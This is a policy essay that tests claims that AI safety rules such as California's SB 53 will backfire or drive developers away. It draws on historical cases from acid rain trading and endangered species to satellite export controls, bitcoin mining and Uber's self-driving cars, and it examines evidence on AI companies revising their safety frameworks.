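Forecasts are also unreliable because the world changes for reasons unrelated to the rule. Discussing EPA's reappraisal of its rule on mercury from power plants, the environmental law blog Legal Planet (2022) notes that some of a rule's expected benefits may occur even without it. It recommends letting companies choose how to comply, which usually costs less and copes better with surprises, and including provisions for relief if costs turn out much higher than expected.

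### The acid rain program

People who think industry exaggerates the cost of regulation often cite the American program against acid rain. Coal-fired power plants emit sulfur dioxide, which forms acid in the atmosphere. In 1990 Congress decided to cap power plants' emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 level. As Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, the government gave plants permits that each allowed one ton of emissions, and plants could use, sell or save them. The 263 most polluting generating units had to take part from 1995, and nearly all fossil-fuel plants from 2000.

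Before the program began, forecasts of the cost of removing a ton ran as high as $1,500, but in 1997 a permit sold for about $100. The head of EPA and the chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers both presented this gap as a success for permit trading.

Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, showed that the comparison was misleading. Most of the early forecasts were for the stricter second phase, so they are not directly comparable with a 1997 price. A low price also can't show why the forecasts were too high. Carlson and colleagues estimated how the cost of removing an additional ton had changed at plants that could switch to low-sulfur coal. Over the decade before 1995, cheaper fuel lowered it by about $200 and better technology by almost $50. Cheaper fuel therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in actual costs,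 but the whole fall explains only about $250 of the $1,400 gap. The rest is presumably because the highest forecasts were too high from the start or were for the second phase.

Low-sulfur coal had become cheaper largely because shipping it by rail cost less. Congress deregulated rail freight rates in 1976 and 1980, and by 1993 the average cost of shipping coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power plants had fallen by more than half. Emissions from the plants the program would cover were falling before it took effect. Schmalensee and Stavins report an estimate that rail deregulation caused about a third of the early reductions in emissions and the permit program about two-thirds.

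Flexible design helped plants save money from cheap coal, and the rest of the savings shouldn't be credited to trading. Some bills in the 1980s would have forced plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from exhaust gas, and plants could then have gained little from cheaper low-sulfur coal. A uniform limit on emission rates would have let them switch fuels without any trading. Carlson and colleagues concluded that the freedom to choose a method mattered more than the permit market. They predicted that in the long run trading would save $784 million a year compared with a uniform limit, and almost $1.6 billion compared with compulsory scrubbers. In 1995 and 1996, though, plants spent about $300 million a year more than the cheapest possible solution would have cost.

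Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, later checked the prediction against what plants did in 2002. They put the savings at about $200 million compared with a uniform limit. They regard this as a lower bound, partly because plants were still using saved permits and had not yet cut emissions to the long-run cap. They also found that trading moved emissions from the West to the more densely populated East and Midwest, which raised health damage by $2.1 billion, or roughly 2 percent, compared with no trading. Even so, later estimates put the whole program's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and its costs at no more than $2 billion, whereas some studies at the time of enactment had predicted that the two would be about equal. More than 95 percent of the benefits came from better human health, which had not been the program's purpose.

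Even the claim that the program cost less than expected needs qualifying. Harrington and colleagues judged the forecast of the first phase's total cost to be accurate, because plants spent heavily on scrubbers and on extra emissions cuts that they could count toward later limits.

Like the program, SB 53 lets companies choose their methods. But Congress could leave that choice to the plants because monitors recorded each plant's emissions continuously, and a plant paid $2,000 for every ton above its permits. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk from an AI model that way. A flexible AI rule might therefore cost little because developers found clever ways to reduce risk or because they did very little, and nobody could tell which from compliance costs alone.

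### Why the record is skewed

Rules change before they take effect. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules which found that regulators had made cost-saving changes to every one during drafting. If the agency doesn't update its forecast after a late change, the final rule will seem to cost less than predicted, even though the forecast was for an earlier version. Critics who warned about that earlier version may have been right.

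California's legislation has the same history. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, whereas the amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) only required them to disclose whether they could. To protect startups, the committee also proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, which the final law set at $500 million. If startups flourish under SB 53, that won't prove opponents of SB 1047 wrong about the earlier bill.

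We will never know what SB 1047 would have cost, and the same is true of every abandoned rule. This could bias the record in either direction. When lawmakers drop a proposal that would have been ruinous, the rules that survive look safer than proposals in general would be. Some harmless proposals are also dropped because of false warnings, and nobody finds out that those warnings were wrong. We don't know which happens more often, so we can't apply a standard discount to new warnings.

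Selection can also skew the record of past forecasts. Companies complain loudly when an agency's cost estimate is too low, and the agency corrects it, but hardly anyone complains when an estimate is too high. Researchers also study some kinds of rules more than others. Eight of the 25 rules in the working paper used economic incentives, though such rules were a tiny fraction of American regulation. Agencies overestimated the costs of these rules most consistently, and Harrington and colleagues worried that they had inadvertently selected rules prone to overestimation.

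Advocates then choose from this skewed record. People who think regulation costs more than promised tend to cite whole programs that grew, such as Superfund, the federal effort to clean up toxic waste sites. Their opponents cite single rules, especially the one on sulfur dioxide. A better method is to decide which features matter for the objection, list the past cases that have them, and only then look at how those cases turned out. People should not rely on a case they would have dismissed if it had ended differently.

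### The California report's use of history

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on regulating AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, and SB 53's drafters set out to implement its recommendations. The report draws on six historical cases, three of which are warnings. Early designers of the internet neglected security, and in 1988 a student's runaway program infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and disease, and oil companies did much the same with climate change. The report also discusses, more briefly, the more encouraging cases of pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts.

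The tobacco case is the most useful for SB 53 because it involves a disclosure rule. From 1966, cigarette packs had to carry a mild warning, which companies had lobbied for in place of stronger ones, and weaker federal regulation overrode tougher state efforts. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that outsiders must verify what companies say. This supports the audits in Illinois's law and suggests that SB 53, which does not require audits, may achieve less than its supporters hope.

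Seat belts are a weaker comparison than the report implies. The report notes that requiring belts neither made American carmakers less competitive nor made cars unaffordable. But every new car sold in the United States needed belts, including imports, and a belt is a cheap part that doesn't change what a car can do. The case shows that a safety rule can be harmless to an industry, but not that a rule will be harmless when it costs a lot or when foreign competitors escape it. The report acknowledges that governments can confine pesticides, buildings and seat belts within borders more easily than computing, that individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society, and that AI companies need not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

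Some people who commented on the draft complained that the cases mostly described policy successes, and proposed other cases. The complaint isn't quite right about tobacco and internet security, which were failures because there was too little regulation or it came too late. None of the six cases is about a rule that itself caused harm. The cases can therefore support the argument that governments should act early and demand information, but they are poor evidence on whether the resulting rules will backfire. The report comes closer to that question in its chapter on thresholds, which mentions an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them. The report warns that such a policy may fail because so many companies decide that it doesn't apply.

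## Testing the claim that a safety rule will make AI less safe

To support a perversity claim, critics must explain how a safety rule could create more danger than it removes. Critics of AI rules can point to several ways a rule might add danger. A developer may do less safety work because the law makes its customers do it. It may weaken a public promise once the law makes the promise binding, or avoid looking for dangers that it would have to report. The public may also relax, mistakenly believing that the law has dealt with the problem, as Governor Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047. Each of these could happen, but a perversity claim also requires the added danger to exceed the rule's direct benefit, which means an offset share above 1.

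### When regulating one company lets another relax

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, work out the first possibility in a mathematical model. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. The developer goes first and brings the technology to a safety level β₀. The specialist then raises it to a final level β₁, and the two companies share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. If the developer's share is δ, the payoffs are:

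Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. Each company pays only for its own work, and its cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, so each further unit costs more than the last. Either company can also walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

In the simplest case, r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The specialist earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, and stops at 0.25, where adding more would cost more than it earns. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and is left with 0.1875.

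Now a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it would have reached anyway. The developer now knows that the specialist must get to 0.49 even if the developer does nothing. By investing nothing, the developer gets half of 0.49, or 0.245, which is more than 0.1875. The specialist does all the work and is left with 0.245 − 0.2401 = 0.0049, barely enough to make the product worth selling. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

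By the same reasoning, the rule reduces safety when the floor, θ, is between 0.375 and 0.5. A developer that invests nothing earns θ/2, which exceeds 0.1875 only if θ is above 0.375. Under a lower floor, the developer behaves as before and safety stays at 0.5. A specialist that has to do everything earns θ/2 − θ², which is negative when θ exceeds 0.5. Above that point, the developer must contribute something to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and safety rises to the level of the floor. The damage is greatest near the bottom of the range, where a floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter.

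| Rule | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

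With floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without any rule. They couldn't reach this outcome on their own, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.3125 by stopping at a safety level of 0.75, and a developer that expected this wouldn't invest 0.5. The rule lets each company rely on the other. The table also shows that the floor of 0.49 backfires because it is weak. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone raises safety just as much as floors on both, though the specialist then earns nothing.

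Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, however the companies divide the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone will backfire, unless one company takes all the revenue. But the range of floors that backfire can be narrow. If the developer received only a tenth of the revenue, the range would run from 0.475 to 0.5. They also consider companies that negotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule. With a floor of 0.49, the developer then takes about 88 percent of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as without the rule, but safety still ends up at 0.49.

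The result assumes that customers will pay more for safer products. Otherwise, the companies would provide no safety without the rule, so the rule could not reduce it. Customers would plausibly pay more for a chatbot that gives safer medical advice, but they are much less likely to pay more to reduce catastrophic risks, whose victims are mostly not the developer's customers. The result also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves undone. A medical software company can check a model's advice to patients, but it would struggle to remove the model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Finally, the result assumes that the regulator can measure safety and make everyone comply.

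Even if all this is true, the result hardly applies to SB 53, which regulates the developer. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described the law as shifting focus from AI's users to its developers. In the model, regulation backfires when there are weak rules for risky uses and none for developers. This makes it more of a warning about the approach Newsom seemed to favor in his veto message, which faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system is used in high-risk settings.

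Laufer and colleagues present no data on real companies. To look for the effect in practice, researchers could study a new safety standard, such as one for medical AI products. They would need to show that developers cut safety work on the models they supply to medical companies but not on their other models, and that finished medical products became less safe as a result. Finding that many products only just meet the standard wouldn't be enough, because some of them may have been less safe before the standard.

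### Landowners who cut their trees early

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 led some landowners to destroy the kind of habitat it was meant to protect, and researchers have measured this effect. The Act prohibits damage to an endangered species' habitat, but it restricts landowners only if the species already lives on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old. Under guidelines from 1985, landowners had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and protecting 200 acres could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 worth of timber. An owner without woodpeckers could legally cut down the trees before any arrived. The National Association of Home Builders told developers that this "scorched earth" technique was the surest way to avoid trouble with the Act.

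Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, investigated how often owners did this. They used a government survey of 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, which surveyors visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot, because woodpeckers were more likely to move into plots with more colonies nearby. They also accounted for the age, species and value of the timber and the type of owner.

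A 50-year-old stand of trees had a 44.1 percent probability of being cut during the survey period if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles. The probability was 50.9 percent if there were 171 colonies, the average for plots in the counties with the most woodpeckers. Owners in those counties also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in places with few woodpeckers. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes. For example, if a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average cutting age would fall by three years.

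They estimated that owners in a region with 961,000 acres of mature pine cut an extra 5,000 to 15,000 acres of it to avoid the Act. Under ideal conditions, that land could have supported 25 to 76 colonies. The lowest estimate is the least certain because it relies on counts of colonies within 5 miles, which, unlike the counts within 10 and 15 miles, had no statistically significant relationship with cutting.

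The Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation Incentives* cites this paper and three others as powerful evidence that the Act "may be endangering endangered species on private land". Lueck and Michael were more careful. They said they could not calculate the net effect, because the Act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and nobody could tell how much of that forest would otherwise have been cut. In terms of the offset share, they estimated the harm from the reaction but not the direct benefit.

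A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, early cutting may have eliminated 21 to 67 potential colonies. The area had 84 colonies on private land in the early 1980s. If all 84 would have disappeared without the Act, the offset share would be between 0.25 and 0.8, and the Act would still have helped. If only half would have disappeared, the share would be between 0.5 and 1.6, and the Act might have done more harm than good.

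Another example, besides woodpeckers, comes from *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006), which estimated that the prospect of restrictions brought land development forward by roughly a year. Habitat parcels also lost value when the government published its map of them.

The reaction in North Carolina seems to have weakened after the government relaxed the rules. Officials halved the required acreage in draft guidelines in 1992. In 1995 they introduced the Safe Harbor program, which promised owners who protected their existing woodpeckers no further restrictions if more arrived. In a working paper, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004), Lueck and Michael found little evidence of early cutting between 1993 and 1997. They warned that their data for this period, from a survey of 530 landowners, were less detailed, which might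 also explain why they found so little. But owners who sold pine needles as mulch, which they could do without disturbing the birds, may have let their trees grow older when woodpeckers were near. This fits the idea that owners cut early to avoid the money they would lose if a woodpecker arrived.

An AI developer might similarly avoid discovering a danger that would trigger a duty. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so a company that investigates less will have less to report. Nobody appears to have done a study of AI developers comparable to Lueck and Michael's, and the incentives differ. A landowner who keeps woodpeckers away escapes the restrictions, whereas SB 53 applies to a developer because of its computing power and revenue, whatever its tests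 reveal. Filing a report also costs far less than giving up a forest, and the law protects employees who reveal that their company is ignoring a danger. The temptation to avoid looking for dangers would be stronger under a rule that blocked a model's release after a bad test result.

Some developers have imposed that kind of rule on themselves. In their safety frameworks, they promise to delay a model or add safeguards if tests show it has certain dangerous abilities. Now that the law can penalize them for breaking such promises, they could avoid penalties by promising less.

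### Have developers weakened their safety frameworks?

Several developers weakened their safety frameworks in 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the security it had in place. Its February 2026 policy promises such a delay only in narrower circumstances, for example when the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Meta changed its stated measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In June, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a test, and substituted a general statement that it applies criteria for acceptable risk.

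*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the before-and-after comparison that these examples lack. Zhu traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers and found 306 substantive changes to existing commitments. In 75 percent of them, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If SB 53 were causing these changes, their share should have risen after the law took effect in January 2026. It fell from 78 percent (113 of 144 changes) to 72 percent (117 of 162). Anthropic's February revision accounts for almost half of the later weakenings. Excluding Anthropic's revisions, the share fell from 76 percent before the law took effect to 60 percent after.

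Developers also added 121 new commitments in the later revisions, compared with 52 in the earlier ones, although Meta alone added 57. A minor change in wording counts the same as the loss of a promise to pause, so these counts can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

Zhu rightly says that his before-and-after comparison supports no causal claim. It covers only a few revisions, and the mix of companies changed, with OpenAI appearing only in the earlier period and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Claude models did most of the classification, and Zhu was the only human who checked it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study. When the models repeated the classification, their results agreed closely on whether a commitment had weakened, but less closely on whether the company had announced the change.

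Developers knew the law was coming, so they might have weakened their frameworks before it took effect, which would make the earlier share misleadingly high. But the revision closest to the deadline doesn't fit this explanation. xAI published it on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect, and it weakened one existing commitment, strengthened three and added five.

Some of the most striking changes came while the frameworks were still entirely voluntary. In 2024 Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". OpenAI dropped a commitment to enable outside research and government access, and kept only a clause that lets it use outside evaluators at its discretion. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, for example doubling, compared with 2020–2024. It removed the example and the dates,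 leaving only "historical rates" as the baseline, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic may also have abandoned an early promise when it released Claude 4 Opus, months before Newsom signed SB 53.

Competition could explain changes both before and after the law. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that a company that slows down loses ground to competitors that don't, so the pressure to weaken promises grows with the commercial stakes. The frameworks support this explanation. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, and Anthropic's new policy makes some delays depend on whether the company is ahead.

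Companies may also have learned that their first promises were badly designed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer might simplify a public document while strengthening what it does internally, or the reverse, and that outsiders can't easily tell which. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse. If GovAI is right about the first point, some of the lost promises never provided any safety.

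Some signs still suggest that regulation influenced the wording. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations", as it put it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft seems to have relaxed its commitment to the legal minimum. The phrase "systemic risk" in xAI's new criteria also comes from European law. Before SB 53 took effect, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Puzzle Over California AI Safety Rules* (2025) reported that companies were working out how to disclose their policies without giving away trade secrets. Protecting those secrets could make a company's framework vaguer without making the company less careful.

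Anthropic has responded differently, by separating its voluntary promises from its legal ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer contains the promise to pause, calls itself a "voluntary framework". Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The law still partly constrains the voluntary policy because, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains, it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The best test of whether the law weakens promises would be to compare successive versions of the compliance document, but outsiders can't do this. Zhu found that Anthropic had published four versions between December 2025 and July 2026 and removed the first three from its website, leaving only its own list of changes.

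Other changes are hard to detect for a similar reason. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require a list of the changes. Zhu found that when companies gave some explanation of their revisions, they failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the changes, and they missed weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. He proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it weakens or strengthens a commitment. This would also help with enforcement, since disputes such as the complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex depend on the exact commitments in a framework.

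So far, there is no good evidence that SB 53 made developers weaken their frameworks more than they would have anyway. Even if it did, a critic would still have to show that developers do less safety work as a result, for instance by comparing the staff time they spend testing each new model. If the law's benefit is small, even a small loss of safety work could outweigh it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that the companies SB 53 would cover were "basically already doing these things".

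### Newsom's false sense of security

In his veto message, reprinted in Mowshowitz (2024), Newsom argued that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security because it did not cover smaller, specialized models, which might prove just as dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, argued that this couldn't be the real reason for the veto, because Newsom had previously worried about the bill's chilling effect on industry and would have been even less likely to sign a broader one. Mowshowitz may be right about Newsom's motives, but Newsom's argument about smaller models could still be correct.

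The bill would have made Californians less safe in this way only if people had overestimated how much it protected them and therefore done less about smaller models. The extra harm from those models would also have had to exceed the harm the bill prevented from large ones. The veto message contains no evidence for any of this. It describes a gap in the bill, but smaller models would have been just as unregulated without the bill. There is also reason to doubt that feeling safer usually has such large effects. Seat belts give drivers a direct reason to feel safe, yet laws requiring people to wear them saved far more lives than were lost to any resulting carelessness.

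A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same gap. The California State Assembly's analysis describes it as a light-touch law for developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". If covering only these models creates false security, SB 53 should create it too, while providing less protection. Newsom did try not to oversell the law, saying that it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

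The same document suggests a more plausible version of his argument. SB 53 provides no systematic way to check that developers follow their frameworks, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Someone who reads a published framework might reasonably assume the state has verified it. An audit requirement like the one in Illinois would address this problem, but extending SB 53 to smaller models would not.

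Lawmakers, at least, do not seem to have relaxed. New York and Illinois passed their own laws after California did, and by December 2026 members of Congress were discussing much stricter ones. They might have done more if SB 53 had failed, but there is no evidence of that. Researchers could test the effect on the public by telling a random half of a survey's participants about SB 53, then asking everyone how worried they are about smaller models and whether they would support rules for them. If those told about the law were less worried and less supportive, that would be some evidence for Newsom's argument. But like the surveys about nudges and carbon taxes, this wouldn't show that any government had failed to act for this reason.

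## Testing the claim that developers will move elsewhere

In August 2024, a week before California's legislature passed SB 1047, OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

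There is a stronger version of this argument than the one in the letter. AI researchers like to work near other AI researchers, so the first departures could lead to more. A company can move to Texas without crossing a national border or getting visas for its staff. California would lose the jobs, the taxes and much of its influence over the technology, and the company would still build the same models.

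Wiener called this a "tired argument". He pointed out that the bill would still apply to companies headquartered elsewhere if they offered their services to Californians (Fortune, 2024). PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports his broader reply that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so leaving to avoid it would make no sense.

If Wiener was right about the bill's reach, this is a good answer to the prediction that companies will move to escape the rule. It doesn't address Lofgren's second prediction, that companies will stay where they are and keep their models out of California. Some founders might also leave because they dislike the state's politics, whether or not leaving saves them anything.

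### When leaving pays

Wiener's reply depends on the difference between location rules and market-access rules. A location rule, such as a limit on factory emissions, applies to activities in a jurisdiction. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells or operates there, wherever they are based. California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens is a market-access rule. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to the ban.

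SB 53 is much closer to the second kind. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. The definition doesn't mention where the company has its headquarters or computers, or whether it does business in California, so a court might have to decide whether the law applies to a company with hardly any connection to the state. But a developer that moved to Texas and kept selling to millions of Californians could not count on being exempt.

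Let C be the yearly compliance cost that a company would avoid by leaving. Let M be the cost of moving, spread over the years in which the company expects to benefit, and let P be its yearly profit from customers in the jurisdiction. Under a location rule, the company leaves if C > M. Under a market-access rule, it must also give up those customers, so it leaves only if C > M + P.

Suppose leaving California would cost a developer $300 million in new offices, lost staff and delayed work. Over ten years that is $30 million a year, ignoring interest. Suppose also that the developer earns $400 million a year in profit from Californians.

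| Yearly compliance cost | Location rule: leaves above $30 million | Market-access rule: leaves above $430 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Stays | Stays |
| $50 million | Leaves | Stays |
| $500 million | Leaves | Leaves |

A company based elsewhere has nothing to move, so under a market-access rule it withdraws if C > P, which is more likely in a small market. If the same developer made only $5 million a year in a small state, it would withdraw rather than spend $20 million on compliance. A small jurisdiction that copies California's law could therefore lose products even if California doesn't.

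The cost of moving, M, is the least certain of the three quantities. A company that already wants to leave, perhaps for lower taxes, may have an M close to zero, so even a cheap rule could be enough to make it go. A founder who hasn't yet chosen a city has nothing to move, so a count of departures would miss companies that started elsewhere because of the rule. But neither group would escape the rule by avoiding California unless it is a location rule or they are willing to do without Californian customers.

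The same reasoning applies to a single product. A company withholds it from a market if complying would cost more than the product would earn there, and it can do so without closing an office. Delaying the launch is cheaper still. Suppose an AI assistant would earn $10 million a month in Europe, and making it comply by launch day would cost $40 million more than spreading the same work over another three months. Launching three months late would lose $30 million in earnings but save $40 million in compliance costs. We should therefore expect many delays, fewer permanently withheld products, and very few companies that leave.

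### American satellites after 1999

People who think strict rules drive industries abroad often cite American satellites. In 1996 the US government moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to lighter Commerce Department rules. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Engineers from two American companies reviewed the Chinese investigation without the required license, and the Defense Department thought they had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure. Congress responded by putting satellites back under ITAR from March 1999, according to a Commerce Department study done with the Air Force (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007).

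The American share of world revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), which repeats these figures from the earlier study, companies lost about $588 million a year in foreign sales in 2003–06 because of the ITAR process. From 2002, the French company Alcatel advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which it said contained no parts subject to American export controls and could therefore be launched on Chinese rockets.

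Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, disputes that the rules caused the decline. The early 2000s followed the dot-com crash, in which the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. By 2013 the American share had risen to 69 percent, higher than before the change, even though satellites were still under ITAR. By then the successor to Alcatel's satellite business had scrapped its ITAR-free line. Its best-selling "ITAR-free" model had never qualified, because some American suppliers had neglected to get export licenses.

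Hoffner's most damaging point is that the statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the customer ordered it. Much of the revenue for 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. This means the usual comparison of the industry before and after strict rules counts many satellites as "before" even though they were bought under strict rules. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2008) adds another cause, which is that governments in Europe, Japan, China and India had decided to build up their own satellite industries.

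The controls may still have done harm. Hoffner concedes that the American share might have risen further without them, and that licensing costs held back the commercial market. The lost sales equaled about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales, but only about 1 percent of its total revenue. These estimates come from a survey of the companies, which wanted the rules relaxed.

The government eventually concluded that it had controlled too much. *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, found that foreign suppliers without such restrictions already sold equivalents of some of the controlled satellites. It also found that the rules put American manufacturers of ordinary communications satellites at a disadvantage with no noticeable benefit to national security. These are futility and jeopardy claims, and the evidence for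 both is good. But the departments wanted to keep some controls, though lighter ones, because a country with little experience in space could still put these satellites to military use.

Export rules mostly moved sales rather than production or research. In the survey for the 2014 study, 23 respondents, or 1.9 percent, said that the rules had caused them to move production or research out of the United States, whereas about a quarter had avoided exporting products covered by ITAR. ITAR applied to American products and parts anywhere in the world, but a French manufacturer that used no American parts could ignore it. SB 53 doesn't favor foreign companies in this way, because a French developer that sells a large enough model to Californians has the same duties as an American one.

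### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners earn new bitcoins by running specialized computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's ledger. Few industries are easier to move, because the machines fit in shipping containers and work anywhere with cheap electricity and an internet connection, and a bitcoin is worth the same wherever it is mined. China announced a ban on mining in May 2021 and enforced it province by province in June. The ban was a pure location rule with a very high C, because miners who stayed and obeyed it had to close.

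The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the world's mining power had already fallen from about 75 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, and that it was zero by July. Between April and August, the American share rose from about 17 to 35 percent and Kazakhstan's from about 8 to 18 percent. Total mining power fell by 38 percent in June, while machines were in transit or in storage, and then began to recover.

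In September 2021 China's share of mining jumped back to about 22 percent, and in January 2022 it was 21 percent, second only to the American share of 38 percent. Miners can hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. Cambridge locates miners by the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, which are groups that share earnings, and miners can disguise those addresses. The researchers suspected that many miners had stayed in China and hidden their location until they felt safer. If so, the ban drove out perhaps half of China's mining, and the earlier reading of zero was wrong.

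Whether this counts as a failure depends on which harm the ban was meant to reduce. If the aim was to reduce the load on China's power grid, every miner that left helped. But carbon emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, and many Chinese miners had used hydropower for part of the year. De Vries and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* that the share of renewable energy in bitcoin mining fell from about 42 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in August 2021. By displacing miners, the ban may have been counterproductive for the climate.

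Catastrophic risk from AI, like harm from carbon emissions but unlike the load on a local grid, doesn't fall much for local people when the source moves away. If a developer moved from California to Nevada and stopped following safety rules, Californians would be in roughly as much danger as if it had stayed and broken the rules there. A rule that covers frontier developers only where they are located could therefore fail badly if they left. But leaving would be much harder for them than it was for bitcoin miners, because they depend on a few thousand specialists who have homes and families, and on customers who care whom they buy from.

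### Uber's self-driving cars

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. The permit cost $150 and required companies to report crashes and when a human driver had to take over. Uber argued that it didn't need the permit because an employee sat behind the wheel, ready to intervene. A week later, California's motor vehicle department revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey had promised light regulation and publicly welcomed them.

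In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but that its software never correctly predicted her path. The employee at the wheel had been looking at her phone, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

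Uber's move out of California is the clearest case of what critics describe, where a company leaves a stricter jurisdiction for a laxer one and someone dies there. But it doesn't show that California's permit made people less safe overall. Uber might have had the same accident in San Francisco, which has more pedestrians, and a permit that mostly required reports might not have prevented it. Uber had also tested cars in Pittsburgh before San Francisco, so it would probably have tested outside California anyway.

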